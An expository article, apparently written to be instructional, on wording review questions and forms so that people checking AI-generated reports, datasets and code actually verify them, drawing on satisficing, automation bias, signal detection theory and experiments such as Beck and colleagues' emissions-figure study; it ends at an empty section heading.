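# Designing review questions that prevent rubber-stamping of AI-generated work

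## How a review question can invite approval without checking

Rubber-stamping means approving work without doing the checking that other people take the approval to certify. AI systems have created many more occasions for it, because they produce reports, datasets and code faster than anyone can read them, and many organisations still want a person to approve this material before it goes any further. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which people no longer label thousands of documents from scratch, but check the labels that an AI system has proposed and fix the wrong ones, which cuts the work from weeks to days. This saving depends on review taking much less time than the original work, and reviewers can finish fastest by approving the labels without checking them.

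A manager who sees a signature approving a set of figures assumes that somebody compared them with their source. If nobody did, the signature does more harm than a blank space would, because it discourages the next reader from checking.

Carelessness explains only some rubber-stamping. A reviewer can read every word of a draft attentively, fix two commas, and approve it without opening the source of its figures. That is also rubber-stamping if readers take the approval to mean that the reviewer checked the figures.

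A review question is any question, checklist item or form field that a reviewer must answer before an organisation accepts the work. Many approval steps have only one, and it is often unwritten. A button marked "Approve", for example, amounts to the question "Is this all right?" The wording of the question determines how much work the reviewer has to do. A reviewer can answer a plausibility question, such as "Does this look accurate?", from the draft's appearance alone. A fact-requesting question asks for a concrete fact that the reviewer must look up, such as a source, a definition or a figure. If a reviewer can answer a question with nothing but the draft, it is a plausibility question, however technical it sounds. "Have you verified all figures against the source?" is a plausibility question because a reviewer can tick "yes" without opening the source. So is "Are the figures properly referenced?",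 because a row of footnotes is enough for a yes.

A question written to force a lookup doesn't force one if the draft already contains the answer. If the AI system has printed "Source: Table 7" under each number, a reviewer can copy "Table 7" into the form without opening the table.

### The 12% fall

Suppose an analyst asks an AI system for a one-page brief on a company's climate record, and the brief contains the sentence "Scope 2 emissions fell 12%, from 50,000 to 44,000 tonnes." Scope 2 is the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol's category for emissions from the electricity, steam, heat and cooling that a company buys. The Protocol is a set of standards for corporate emissions accounting. According to GHG Protocol's *Detailed Summary of Responses from Scope 2 Guidance Stakeholder Survey* (2023), its 2015 guidance requires companies to report these emissions by two methods. The location-based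 method uses the average emission intensity of the grids on which a company operates. The market-based method reflects the company's own decisions about which electricity to buy.

Both totals can come from the same meter readings. Suppose the company used 102,000 megawatt-hours last year, on a grid that emits half a tonne per megawatt-hour. Its location-based total is 51,000 tonnes. If it bought 14,000 of those megawatt-hours under a wind-power contract that counts as zero emissions, and the rest counts at the grid's average, its market-based total is 44,000 tonnes. The year before, it used 100,000 megawatt-hours, so its location-based total was 50,000 tonnes.

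The AI system took the earlier year's figure from the location-based table and the later year's from the market-based table. Using location-based figures for both years, emissions rose 2%, from 50,000 to 51,000 tonnes. The brief omits the earlier year's market-based total, so nobody can calculate the market-based change.

Nothing visible in the sentence is wrong. Both numbers match the company's own report, the subtraction and percentage are correct, and a 12% fall is the sort of thing companies announce. A reviewer asked "Does this look accurate?" will probably say yes, and will be answering truthfully, because the sentence does look accurate.

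If the question is instead "Which table does each figure come from, and which Scope 2 definition does it use?", the reviewer has to open the company's report, find 50,000 in one table and 44,000 in another, and write "location-based" beside one number and "market-based" beside the other. The reviewer has then recorded the mismatch on the form in their own words, even if they suspected nothing beforehand.

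Reviewers still need some knowledge, since a person who has never heard of the two methods may write down both terms and see no problem. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, only 21% of the online crowdworkers who served as reviewers recognised a correct figure as correct on a table where the answer depended on this distinction. The definitions can also change. Keslio's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Guidance Definition*, a consultancy's reference page, lists the Scope 2 revision as unfinished in July 2026. A question that requires the reviewer to name the definition in use will remain useful after such a revision better than a question with one method written into it.

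### Settling for a good-enough answer

Survey researchers studied a similar problem long before anyone reviewed AI drafts. To answer a survey question properly, a respondent must work out what it means, search memory for relevant facts, combine them into a judgement and fit that judgement to the options offered. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, examined the hypothesis that people often choose a satisfactory answer when the best one would take a lot of thought and motivation. The word "satisficing" comes from the study of decision-making, where it means accepting the first adequate option instead of searching for the best one.

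The later, fuller version of the theory allows for degrees of satisficing. A respondent may rush through searching for information and judging it, or may skip both steps and pick an answer that seems reasonable, such as the first tolerable option, agreement with whatever the question asserts, or the status quo. Satisficing is more likely when the question is harder or the respondent is less able or less motivated.

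Satisficing theory applies fairly well to the brief. To answer "Does this look accurate?" fully, a reviewer would have to find the company's report, locate two tables and compare their headings, which might take ten minutes. An acceptable answer takes two seconds. This triggers satisficing because the form accepts both answers and records them as the same tick, so nobody who reads it afterwards can tell whether the reviewer did the research. The form can prevent this by requiring an answer that a reviewer cannot acceptably give without the research, such as a table number and the name of a method, provided the draft does not already supply them.

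A question that asks for a fact is harder to answer than one that asks whether something is plausible, and people are more likely to satisfice when a question is difficult. Faced with forty figures and a box to fill in for each, a tired reviewer may write "annual report" forty times without checking any of them. The lookup therefore has to take little more effort than faking an answer, and the answer has to be specific enough that someone could catch a fake.

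Telling reviewers how much accuracy matters may help somewhat, since under the theory people with more motivation should satisfice less, but it leaves the form unchanged. A busy reviewer can still tick the box in two seconds, and the manager cannot tell from the completed forms whether anyone heeded the appeal.

### Agreement, smooth prose and trust in the machine

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with an assertion whatever its content. Survey researchers recognise it when the same respondents agree with both a statement and its opposite. One explanation is satisficing, in which people look first for reasons why a claim might be true, usually find one, and stop there. Another is politeness, or deference to whoever wrote the claim. Either explanation suggests that reviews are prone to acquiescence, because a draft consists largely of assertions, and a question like "Is this correct?",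 where "yes" means "approve", invites agreement with all of them at once.

A question that gives the reviewer no claim to agree with, such as "Which table does this figure come from?", is more reliable than "What is wrong with this?" The first can't be answered with a yes. The second encourages objections, but a reviewer who hasn't opened the company's report may query sound sentences as readily as the faulty one.

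Fluency is the ease with which a person takes in or recalls something, and people use it as a clue when judging other things. In *Familiarity and Recollection in Heuristic Decision Making*, Schwikert and Curran (2014) recorded the electrical activity of participants' brains while they compared the sizes of cities. People who recognise both names and follow what psychologists call the fluency heuristic pick the city whose name comes to mind more readily. This works fairly well for city sizes because people hear more about large cities.

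Psychologists have found that people tend to rate a statement as truer when it is easy to read or when they have met it before. This research mostly used short trivia statements, but the finding probably extends to a page of corporate prose. When a person wrote the page, fluency is some evidence of sound work, because a muddled sentence often reflects a muddled analysis. A language model writes an equally smooth sentence whether or not the two figures in it belong together. Fluency is therefore much weaker evidence in AI-generated work, but there is little reason to think that readers have stopped relying on it.

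Words like "look", "read", "seem", "clear" and "professional" are easy to spot in existing review forms, and they lead reviewers to rely on fluency by directing attention to the surface of the text. A question avoids this when its answer lies elsewhere. For example, a reviewer could be asked which heading appears above 44,000 in the company's own report. The answer is "market-based", however well the brief reads.

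Beck and colleagues define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated decisions and AI recommendations. Overreliance occurs when a person accepts output that is wrong. Research they review suggests that the bias grows when an algorithm has already performed well, and that people who see a system's strengths before its weaknesses rely on it more and make more errors. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to distrust automated decisions. It increases after people watch an algorithm err, even if the algorithm outperforms humans overall. A reviewer's trust in an AI system can therefore rise or fall with recent experience, regardless of the quality of the draft under review.

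A review question can invite approval without checking when it presents the AI's answer as something to confirm. The question in Beck and colleagues' experiment did this by stating an emissions value, adding "according to the AI", and then asking "Is this correct?" Deleting "according to the AI" would not achieve much, since most reviewers know where their drafts come from. A better remedy is to ask a question whose answer would be the same whoever had written the draft, such as "What location-based total does the company report for last year?" A reviewer who looks up the total and finds 51,000 doesn't need to judge how reliable the AI system is.

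### Reviewing with the answer in view

Each of these tendencies affects a person who already has a finished answer to look at. Survey methodologists call this arrangement dependent verification, in which the verifier sees the outcome of the original work and reviews it for errors. In *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) measured how many errors such verifiers miss. One task was listing, in which field workers write down every housing unit in an area so that researchers can draw a sample. Listers who started from an incomplete list added only 81% of the missing units. Another task was coding, or sorting written answers, such as a person's description of their job, into standard categories. Coders who checked other people's codes missed at least 50% of the errors.

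These were people checking other people's work, so the weakness is not peculiar to AI. Evidence from outside the document may explain much of the gap between the two tasks. A lister walking down the street can see a house that is missing from the list, while a control coder has little to look at except the written answer and a code that already seems reasonable. However, the experiments were not designed to compare the tasks.

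Lyberg and colleagues set out four principles to explain errors of this kind, and Beck and colleagues restate them for AI-generated suggestions. Two of the principles overlap with satisficing and automation bias, but add points that matter for question design.

People try to save mental effort, so they accept a suggested input without evaluating it thoroughly. Beck and colleagues draw attention to the effect of making one answer take more effort than another. On many forms, "approve" takes one click, while "reject" opens a box for reasons. Survey respondents quickly learn this sort of pattern and begin to choose whichever answer avoids the follow-up. Uneven effort is therefore a trigger for unchecked approval, regardless of how hard the question is. A form removes this trigger by requiring equal work for both verdicts, for example by asking for the table and the definition before the reviewer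 chooses either one.

People also decide by heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace an assessment of each case. Beck and colleagues give the example of first impressions, where the quality of the opening items may fix a reviewer's view of everything that follows. A single question about a whole document encourages this. A reviewer who finds the first two paragraphs of the brief in order can answer "Is the brief accurate?" with some confidence before reaching the emissions sentence. Asking about each figure separately makes it harder to judge them all by one impression, but it takes longer the more figures there are.

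Liking an author, being familiar with them or thinking them competent can overrule a reviewer's reasoning. With AI, this is close to automation bias, but it also happens with people. A colleague who forwards a brief with the words "had a quick look, seems fine" has the same effect as a trusted brand of software. Any question that brings in the author's standing, such as "Are you happy with the analyst's figures?", triggers this effect, whether the author is a human or a machine. Asking where a figure came from keeps the author out of the question.

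The remaining principle is that people expect a system to be logical, not random. They assume that its suggestions follow some structured pattern and rely on that pattern more than they should. Beck and colleagues derived no test of this principle, because they could neither manipulate the expectation directly nor observe it, so it has less support than the others. Still, it describes the Scope 2 error fairly well. Comparing 50,000 with 44,000 makes sense only if both numbers belong to one series, and the reader assumes that they do without noticing. For the same reason, nineteen correct figures on a page can make the twentieth seem correct. Asking "Are the figures consistent with one another?" strengthens the assumption, since 50,000, 44,000 and 12% are consistent. Requiring the reviewer to state the source and definition of each number separately removes it.

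Survey organisations also have a more radical method, independent verification, in which the verifier does the work again without seeing the original result and someone then compares the two versions. The verifier has no existing answer to agree with, no fluent text to be swayed by and no machine to trust. Lyberg and colleagues point out that this method costs more, is more complex to administer and is still subject to error. For example, two well-trained listers who cover the same streets will produce different lists.

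Statisticians in clinical trials often use a version of the method in which two programmers write the same analysis separately and compare outputs. A known weakness is that if both programmers misread the protocol in the same way, their outputs match and the comparison misses the error. Similarly, an independent reviewer of the Scope 2 brief who did not know about the two methods could take 50,000 and 44,000 from the same two tables and confirm the false fall.

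A question that asks for facts gives a little of this independence with less work. The reviewer does not rewrite the brief, but does go back to the company's report for two numbers and their headings. How independent the check is depends on the order of the steps. If the reviewer sees 44,000 in the draft and then searches the report for it, they will find it, and may be more reassured than they should be. If they look up "last year's location-based Scope 2 total" before seeing the draft's figure, they will find 51,000 and the conflict will be obvious. A step that makes the reviewer think or commit to something before approving is a forcing prompt, known in the research literature as a cognitive forcing function. Asking about tables and definitions is more reliable than asking the reviewer to search for the number alone, because a reviewer who reads the headings will catch the error in either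 order.

### Counting misses and false alarms

All of this is theory, and whether a given question works has to be measured. A reviewer can err by approving a faulty item (a miss) or by rejecting or changing a sound one (a false alarm). Beck and colleagues call these errors undercorrection and overcorrection, and compute misses as a share of the faulty items and false alarms as a share of the sound ones. Accuracy combines both into the share of all items that the reviewer handled correctly.

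Suppose 10 of 100 drafts are faulty. A reviewer catches 6 of the faulty drafts (60%) and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 sound ones (10%). The reviewer therefore judges 6 faulty and 81 sound drafts correctly, an accuracy of 87%, and misses 4 faulty drafts.

The same reviewer might, after complaints about needless queries, become more reluctant to object. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for tasks such as watching a radar screen, provides a way to describe the change. Imagine that each draft arouses some amount of doubt. Sound drafts arouse varying amounts, faulty drafts also vary but arouse more on average, and the reviewer objects whenever the doubt passes a certain level. That level is the response threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, and it expresses how well the reviewer tells faulty drafts from sound ones, whatever their readiness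 to object. If doubt follows a normal curve of equal spread for both kinds of draft, one can calculate sensitivity from the two rates:

*d′* = *z*(share of faulty drafts flagged) − *z*(share of sound drafts flagged)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve. For the reviewer above, *z*(0.60) is about 0.25 and *z*(0.10) is about −1.28, so *d′* is about 1.5. The threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average doubt that a sound draft arouses. If it rises to 1.79 and sensitivity (*d′*) stays the same, the reviewer flags 40% of the faulty drafts and 3.7% of the sound ones. About 3 of the 90 sound drafts are then wrongly flagged, and accuracy rises to about 91%, even though the reviewer misses 6 faulty drafts instead of 4.

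The reviewer's accuracy has improved, but 50% more faulty drafts now go out with the reviewer's approval. The table compares the reviewer before and after this change with a reviewer who approves everything and one whose better question raises the catch rate to 80% without changing the false alarm rate.

| Reviewer | Faults caught (of 10) | Misses | False alarms (of 90) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
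| Approves everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 10% | 6 | 4 | 9 | 87% |
| Same sensitivity, higher threshold | 4 | 6 | about 3 | about 91% |
| Higher sensitivity, catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 8 | 2 | 9 | 89% |

The reviewer who approves every draft scores 90% on accuracy, higher than the reviewers who catch 60% and 80% of faults. When most drafts are sound, accuracy mostly measures how rarely a reviewer raises objections.

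The ranking also depends on the mix of drafts. If 50 of the 100 were faulty, the reviewer with the lower threshold would score 75% and the one with the higher threshold about 68%, though neither has changed. A team that tested review questions on a batch full of errors could therefore choose a different question from a team that tested them on ordinary work.

A low threshold is not always right. Raising it in the example spares the authors between 5 and 6 false alarms but lets 2 more faults through, which is worthwhile if a miss does less than about 2.8 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true for an internal newsletter, but it probably isn't for a figure in a published climate report.

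Acquiescence and trust in the machine raise a reviewer's threshold, the level of doubt at which they object. An instruction to "be sceptical" or a question that presumes error can lower it again, but reviewers will then flag more sound drafts as well as catch more faults. A lower threshold does not help a reviewer recognise the fault in the Scope 2 sentence, because the faulty version looks the same as a sound one. A reviewer who never opens the company's report therefore has a sensitivity of zero for this fault. If all ten faults in 100 drafts were of this type and the reviewer flagged a tenth of all drafts on instinct, they would catch 1 fault and raise 9 false alarms, for an accuracy of 82%. The reviewer could bring accuracy back up to 90% by never objecting.

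The reviewer can tell the faulty brief from a sound one only with new information, which comes from looking up the table and the definition. A question that prompts this lookup should raise the catch rate without a matching rise in false alarms. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether it has, because accuracy can rise by the same few points whether the reviewer notices more faults or has stopped objecting. Testing a question therefore requires measuring both rates on a set of drafts where someone already knows which ones are faulty.

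## Experiments on the form of the answer: approve, flag or correct

Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions figures measured both misses and false alarms, and varied how much work it took to object. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people for online tasks, and had each review ten figures. Each screen showed a table from a company's report and a prompt such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's value chain.) The reviewer chose "Correct" or "Incorrect". Rules at the bottom of the screen said that a valid figure had to cover the whole company, be an absolute amount, not a percentage, be in tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, and belong to the right scope.

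In what is known as a Wizard of Oz study, the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI system, so that they could decide which figures were wrong and how. They copied the kinds of error that language models had made on similar tables.

The researchers varied three things independently and assigned reviewers at random to the eight combinations (a 2×2×2 design). Half of the reviewers had to type the correct value whenever they chose "Incorrect", while the rest only had to click. Half saw three wrong suggestions at the start and half saw three right ones. Half could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, by finishing among the most accurate 10%. Everyone then reviewed the same seven tables in random order, and only these counted towards the results. Four had a wrong suggestion and three had a right one, so a reviewer who approved all seven would have scored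 43%.

### Having to type the right value

Reviewers who had to supply a corrected value objected less often. They missed more faulty figures but raised fewer false alarms, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the requirement had no effect. When Beck and colleagues used a regression to adjust for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but the reductions in objections and false alarms remained statistically significant.

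The size of the shift is easier to see in Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, the doctoral dissertation that contains an earlier version of the study. Its regression table gives each effect as a departure from a baseline reviewer, who in this case is a young Asian American woman with a below-average liking for AI, working faster than three-quarters of the others, with no bonus on offer and no errors at the start. Converted into percentages, the coefficients give these rates for her:

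| | Click "Incorrect" only | Click and type the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Misses (share of faulty figures) | 31.5% | 33.9% |
| False alarms (share of sound figures) | 37.4% | 32.0% |
| Accuracy on the seven tables | 65.4% | 66.5% |

Only the fall in false alarms is statistically significant. The rise in misses is uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of nearly 7. Sensitivity (*d′*), calculated from these rates, hardly changed: it is about 0.8 without the typing requirement and 0.9 with it. The requirement mainly raised the response threshold.

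Whether that is harmful depends on the work. If 10% of the figures were faulty, the rates in the table would mean about 20 fewer false alarms and one extra miss per 400 figures. That trade is worthwhile unless a miss does about 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, but this ratio is very rough because the effect on misses is uncertain.

The higher threshold has two plausible explanations. Typing a number takes more time and effort than clicking, and a reviewer who suspects an error may not know the right value. If the form accepts an objection only with a correction, that reviewer has to approve the figure or invent a number. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, which call for different remedies. Easier typing would reduce the effort, but a reviewer who doesn't know the right value needs a way to record a doubt without resolving it, such as a "cannot confirm" option.

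The preprint's abstract makes the result sound worse than it was. Beck and colleagues wrote that requiring corrections "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept incorrect suggestions, but they did not mention the fall in false alarms or the unchanged accuracy. "Engagement" is also a doubtful description of what fell. Reviewers who had to supply corrections objected less, but Beck reports in the dissertation that they also took longer, though some of that time must have gone on typing.

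The final version appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026. In its abstract, Beck and colleagues dropped the claim about engagement and wrote that participants "made fewer corrections overall and more often accepted incorrect suggestions". They also removed the phrase "dangerous overreliance" about people who like automation and said only that these people more often accepted incorrect suggestions. The new wording is closer to the data, but the abstract still leaves out the false alarms. The experiment found that asking for corrections makes reviewers more reluctant to object, but a manager who read only the abstract would conclude that it makes review worse.

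### Early errors, bonuses, attitudes and haste

Three wrong suggestions at the start had no clear effect on how reviewers handled the next seven. This counts against the idea that first impressions determine how a reviewer judges everything that follows, at least over ten short items. The bonus had no meaningful effect either. It may have been too small, since its expected value was about 7.5 pence for a reviewer with an average chance of winning. Beck and colleagues also suggest that reviewers may already have been doing their best on a difficult task.

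In the dissertation's analysis, reviewers who were offered the bonus and also had to type corrections objected even less than expected from the typing requirement alone. Beck found this hard to interpret. It may be a chance finding, because it was one of several combinations tested, and adding such combinations to the preprint's models did not meaningfully change the main results.

About 1,230 of the reviewers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those who liked AI more missed more faults, raised somewhat fewer false alarms and were less accurate overall. Part of the accuracy gap arose because four out of seven figures were faulty, which favored people who object readily. At the dissertation's rates of misses and false alarms, the people who liked AI more would have been the more accurate group if fewer than about a quarter of the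 figures had been faulty. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may also explain the gap.

Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. But in the dissertation's regression, the coefficients for some differences between ethnic groups are larger, as is the one for the difference between the fastest reviewers and the rest. For the baseline reviewer, moving from the fastest quarter to the next-fastest cuts misses from about 32% to 21% and raises false alarms only from 37% to 39%, which is a gain in sensitivity. Slowing down further adds little, which may be why the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero.

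People who rush may differ from others in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that slowing them down would help. Still, it suggests that a review form could target the time people spend reviewing. Making it easier or harder to object shifted people's threshold for objecting, whereas those who spent at least a moderate amount of time caught more faults with almost the same rate of false alarms.

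### Errors that a reviewer can see and errors of definition

The reviewers' success depended heavily on the type of error:

| Error in the suggested figure | Share of reviewers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number, such as two digits swapped | 82% |
| Right table, wrong cell (another year or scope) | about 77% |
| Figure that breaks one of the rules for a valid value | 31% |

A reviewer can catch swapped digits by searching the table for the suggested number and not finding it. A number from the wrong cell will be in the table, so the reviewer also has to read the row and column headings, as most did. A definition error can pass both checks. For example, a row labelled "Scope 1" might cover only a company's European factories. The number would be in the table with the right year and scope, but it would be wrong because the rules require a figure for the whole company.

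More than two-thirds of reviewers missed the definition error even though the rules were printed on every screen. The question "Is this correct?" may have contributed, because it covers the number, the year, the scope and every rule at once. A reviewer who has matched the number and its headings can feel that they have answered it. Separate questions would make this less likely. A form could ask which facilities the row covers and what unit it uses, and require the reviewer to copy the wording from the company's table. The reviewer would then see "European factories" next to a rule that says "whole company".

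Beck and colleagues did not test such questions, so their experiment doesn't show how much the questions would raise the 31%. They might do little for reviewers who don't understand the terms. Only 21% of reviewers recognised the correct Scope 2 figure from a BlackBerry table, and the other 79% wrongly treated it as an error.

The BlackBerry table was probably one of the three sound items that counted. If so, it alone added about 26 percentage points to the overall false alarm rate. False alarms may then have fallen under the typing requirement partly because some people who were puzzled by this table could not give the right value and clicked "Correct" instead. They would have reached the right verdict without understanding the figure any better.

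A lower threshold would catch more definition errors but would also cause more false alarms on tables like BlackBerry's. The reviewer needs to know what the definition means, from training or from an explanation beside the question. Otherwise, the organisation has to send these items to someone who does. In the dissertation, Beck recommends expert review for these errors.

Thousands of reviewers took part, but they judged only four faulty tables among the seven that counted, so the catch rate for each type of error rests on very few examples. The definition error may have been hard to catch partly because its table was confusing. Crowdworkers may behave differently from an analyst whose name goes on a published report, and Beck and colleagues warn against generalising to experts, students or volunteers. The experiment had no group that extracted the figures without seeing a suggestion, so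 it cannot show how many errors the suggestions caused. Ten items may be too few for fatigue to set in, and the burden of typing corrections could grow over a longer session.

The reviewers already had the source table on the screen, unlike many people who check AI drafts. In an office, the reviewer may have to find the source report first, so checking takes more effort than it did here. Objecting often takes more effort too, since it can mean writing to the author, waiting for a reply and reading the draft again. The effect on the threshold could therefore be larger in ordinary work, though nobody has shown this with the same design.

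### What survey experiments add

Beck and colleagues describe the drop in objections as a replication of a robust finding about filter questions in surveys. A filter question asks whether something applies to the respondent, such as whether they bought a coat last month, and a "yes" brings further questions about it. Surveys can ask these follow-ups straight after each "yes" (the interleaved order) or after all the filter questions (the grouped order). People say "yes" less often in the interleaved order because they learn that saying "yes" leads to more questions.

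A review form can use the grouped order, with the reviewer giving a verdict on all forty figures before correcting the ones they flagged. This would probably work best the first time, because someone who reviews a batch every week knows they will have to correct whatever they flag, wherever the corrections come on the form.

Other survey experiments compare "tick all that apply" with a forced choice, in which respondents must answer yes or no to every item. Researchers randomly assign people to one format and give both groups the same list. People generally select more items and take longer when they have to answer each one. One explanation is that a tick-all list lets them satisfice by stopping once they have ticked a few. A blank box is also ambiguous, because it can mean "no" or "I didn't read this one".

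An instruction to "mark any figures that are wrong" is a tick-all-that-apply question. A reviewer who does nothing has approved everything, and nobody can tell afterwards which figures they looked at. Requiring a verdict on each figure removes approval by default. It does not guarantee that the reviewer checks each figure, since they may spend any extra time on the form just clicking.

Agree-disagree questions encourage acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. A survey can ask people whether they agree that "my health is good" or ask them to rate their health from very bad to very good. Methodologists call the second form item-specific because its answer options describe the thing being asked about. When the same respondents answer questions in both forms, the item-specific versions tend to give more reliable measurements. On a review form, "Do you agree that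 the figure is location-based?" could become "Which method does the company's table use?", with the options "location-based", "market-based" and "the table does not say".

These comparisons mostly concern opinions and behaviour, where researchers seldom know each person's true answer. They show that the answer format changes what people report and how long they take, but without items that have known errors, they cannot show whether a format would help reviewers catch more faults.

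### Letting reviewers rewrite the draft

Many organisations ask for no verdict. The reviewer edits the AI's draft until it seems good enough, and the organisation treats the edited version as approved. An experiment at Yale University is relevant to this practice, although it was not designed to test review. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. They worked alone or with a chatbot based on one of 13 language models, and experienced professionals graded the results out of 7.

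For the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also collected answers from the models alone. Participants working alone averaged 3.52, and those with a chatbot averaged 4.34. The models' own answers improved by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged above 6, but the work of people using the chatbots stayed at about 4.35 whichever model they used.

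People using the weaker models produced better work than the AI did alone, but those using the strongest models produced worse work than the AI did. Merali concludes that participants degraded the output of the best models, bringing its quality closer to that of their own work. Such unnecessary changes would count as false alarms.

The design doesn't establish that participants made the AI's drafts worse by editing them. Merali collected the AI-only answers separately, so the study didn't compare drafts with edited versions of the same drafts. Participants talked to a chatbot and may have asked it for an outline, help with one paragraph or a complete answer, and those who never asked for a complete answer had no draft to spoil. Participants were also split among 13 models and a control group. If there were about 500 of them and the split was even, each group had fewer than 40 people, which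 makes a modest upward trend easy to miss.

Participants had no obvious financial reason to make good answers worse. They received $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more, so submitting a typical answer from one of the best models unchanged would have doubled their pay. They either did not get an answer that good or did not recognise it. Researchers could test this directly by saving the AI's draft, grading it before and after editing, and counting how many changes fixed a fault and how many introduced one.

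An organisation can collect the same information by requiring reviewers to give a reason for each substantive change, such as "the table gives 51,000, not 50,000". This will probably reduce edits of every kind, including useful ones, because having to give a reason makes objecting more work, as having to supply a correction did in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

### Making approval and objection cost the same

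If objecting takes more work than approving, the form favours approval. A designer can correct this by making it easier to object. Beck and colleagues suggest dividing the work, with one group judging whether each figure is right and another correcting the flagged ones. The first group then has no reason to avoid objecting, and its reviewers can flag an error without knowing the right answer. The extra work moves to the second group, which will have to deal with more false alarms.

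The alternative is to make approving a figure as much work as objecting to it, by having every reviewer enter the value from the source, with its row and column headings, before seeing the suggested one. This takes longer for every correct figure, whereas making objections easier adds work only for the figures that somebody flags.

Beck and colleagues' result supports the claim that unequal effort changes how readily people object. Their experiment did not include a group that had to enter a value for both verdicts, so a separate experiment is needed to test whether equal effort, spent on a lookup, would also make people better at recognising faults.

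## Experiments on questions asked before a reviewer may approve

A form can also require the reviewer to stop and think before approving. Hospitals used such forcing prompts before AI researchers did, for example by having doctors run through a checklist or take a "diagnostic time-out" before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to decisions people make with AI advice.

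### Waiting, committing and asking for advice

Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrates.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Others got one of three forcing prompts. The "on demand" version showed the suggestion only to people who clicked a button. In the "update" version, people chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. The "wait" version made people wait 30 seconds while it displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. Another group had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people, who each tried two designs, although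 for some people one of the two was an exploratory design that Buçinca and colleagues left out of their results. The table shows how people did on meals where the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Forcing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

A forcing prompt more than tripled the share of right choices, but people with no AI still did much better. Participants also had to choose a replacement, and when both choices are counted together, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

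Over all the meals, forcing prompts made almost no difference to accuracy. People correctly chose what to remove 57% of the time with them and 56% of the time with a plain explanation. The AI was right on three meals in four, so these averages imply that success on those meals fell from about 72% to about 67%. People with forcing prompts therefore rejected more of the wrong suggestions (52% instead of 36%) and slightly more of the right ones (33% instead of 28%). Sensitivity (*d′*) rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. This calculation uses rounded averages, but it suggests that the prompts helped people tell wrong suggestions from right ones, as well as making them more willing to disagree.

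Buçinca and colleagues also reported that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Average ratings for trust and preference did not differ significantly between forcing prompts and plain explanations, although people found the forcing prompts more complex. No forcing prompt clearly outperformed the other two, so we can't tell from the experiment which one reduced overreliance most. The claim rests on correlations, in which people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. The same correlations would appear if trusting people followed advice more readily under any design.

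The dislike was clearer among people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy mental effort, who trusted and liked the forcing prompts significantly less than plain explanations. But they also gained more from the prompts. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct decisions rose from 2% to 11%. The other participants' share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. Forcing prompts may therefore be least helpful for the reviewers who are most inclined to skip the thinking.

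The update version is like looking up a figure before seeing the one in the draft, but it had no clear advantage over a 30-second wait. This may be because people made their first choice from the same photograph, without any new information about the carbohydrates in the meal. Answering first should help more when the reviewer gets the answer from a source that the draft's author may have misread.

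### Explanations phrased as questions

A prompt can also direct the reviewer to a particular weakness. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people judged whether statements were logically valid. Some received an AI's verdict with a conventional explanation, some received the relevant information as a question, and some received no feedback. For example, instead of explaining that one cold winter doesn't prove the climate has stopped warming, a system could ask whether it does. People who got questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than either of the other groups.

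A question like this works by pointing at the weak step in an argument, so whoever writes it must already know where that step is. This is harder when the AI system wrote the draft under review, because a system that had detected the two Scope 2 methods would probably not have mixed them up. Logical fallacies are also unusual because a careful reader can detect them from the statement alone, whereas no one could detect the false 12% fall with only the brief.

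Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* presents such questions as a way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users. In *Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) offer a larger set of questions, classified in a way inspired by Socratic questioning. They intend these questions for a "reflection machine" that questions people while they make decisions.

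Giving people the full reasoning can work better than having them work out part of it themselves. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people suggested solutions with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. In one study 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, and full explanations reduced it further. This may be because people can check a full explanation directly on tasks like these, which would help them more than the extra effort of filling a gap.

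### Asking what a step assumes

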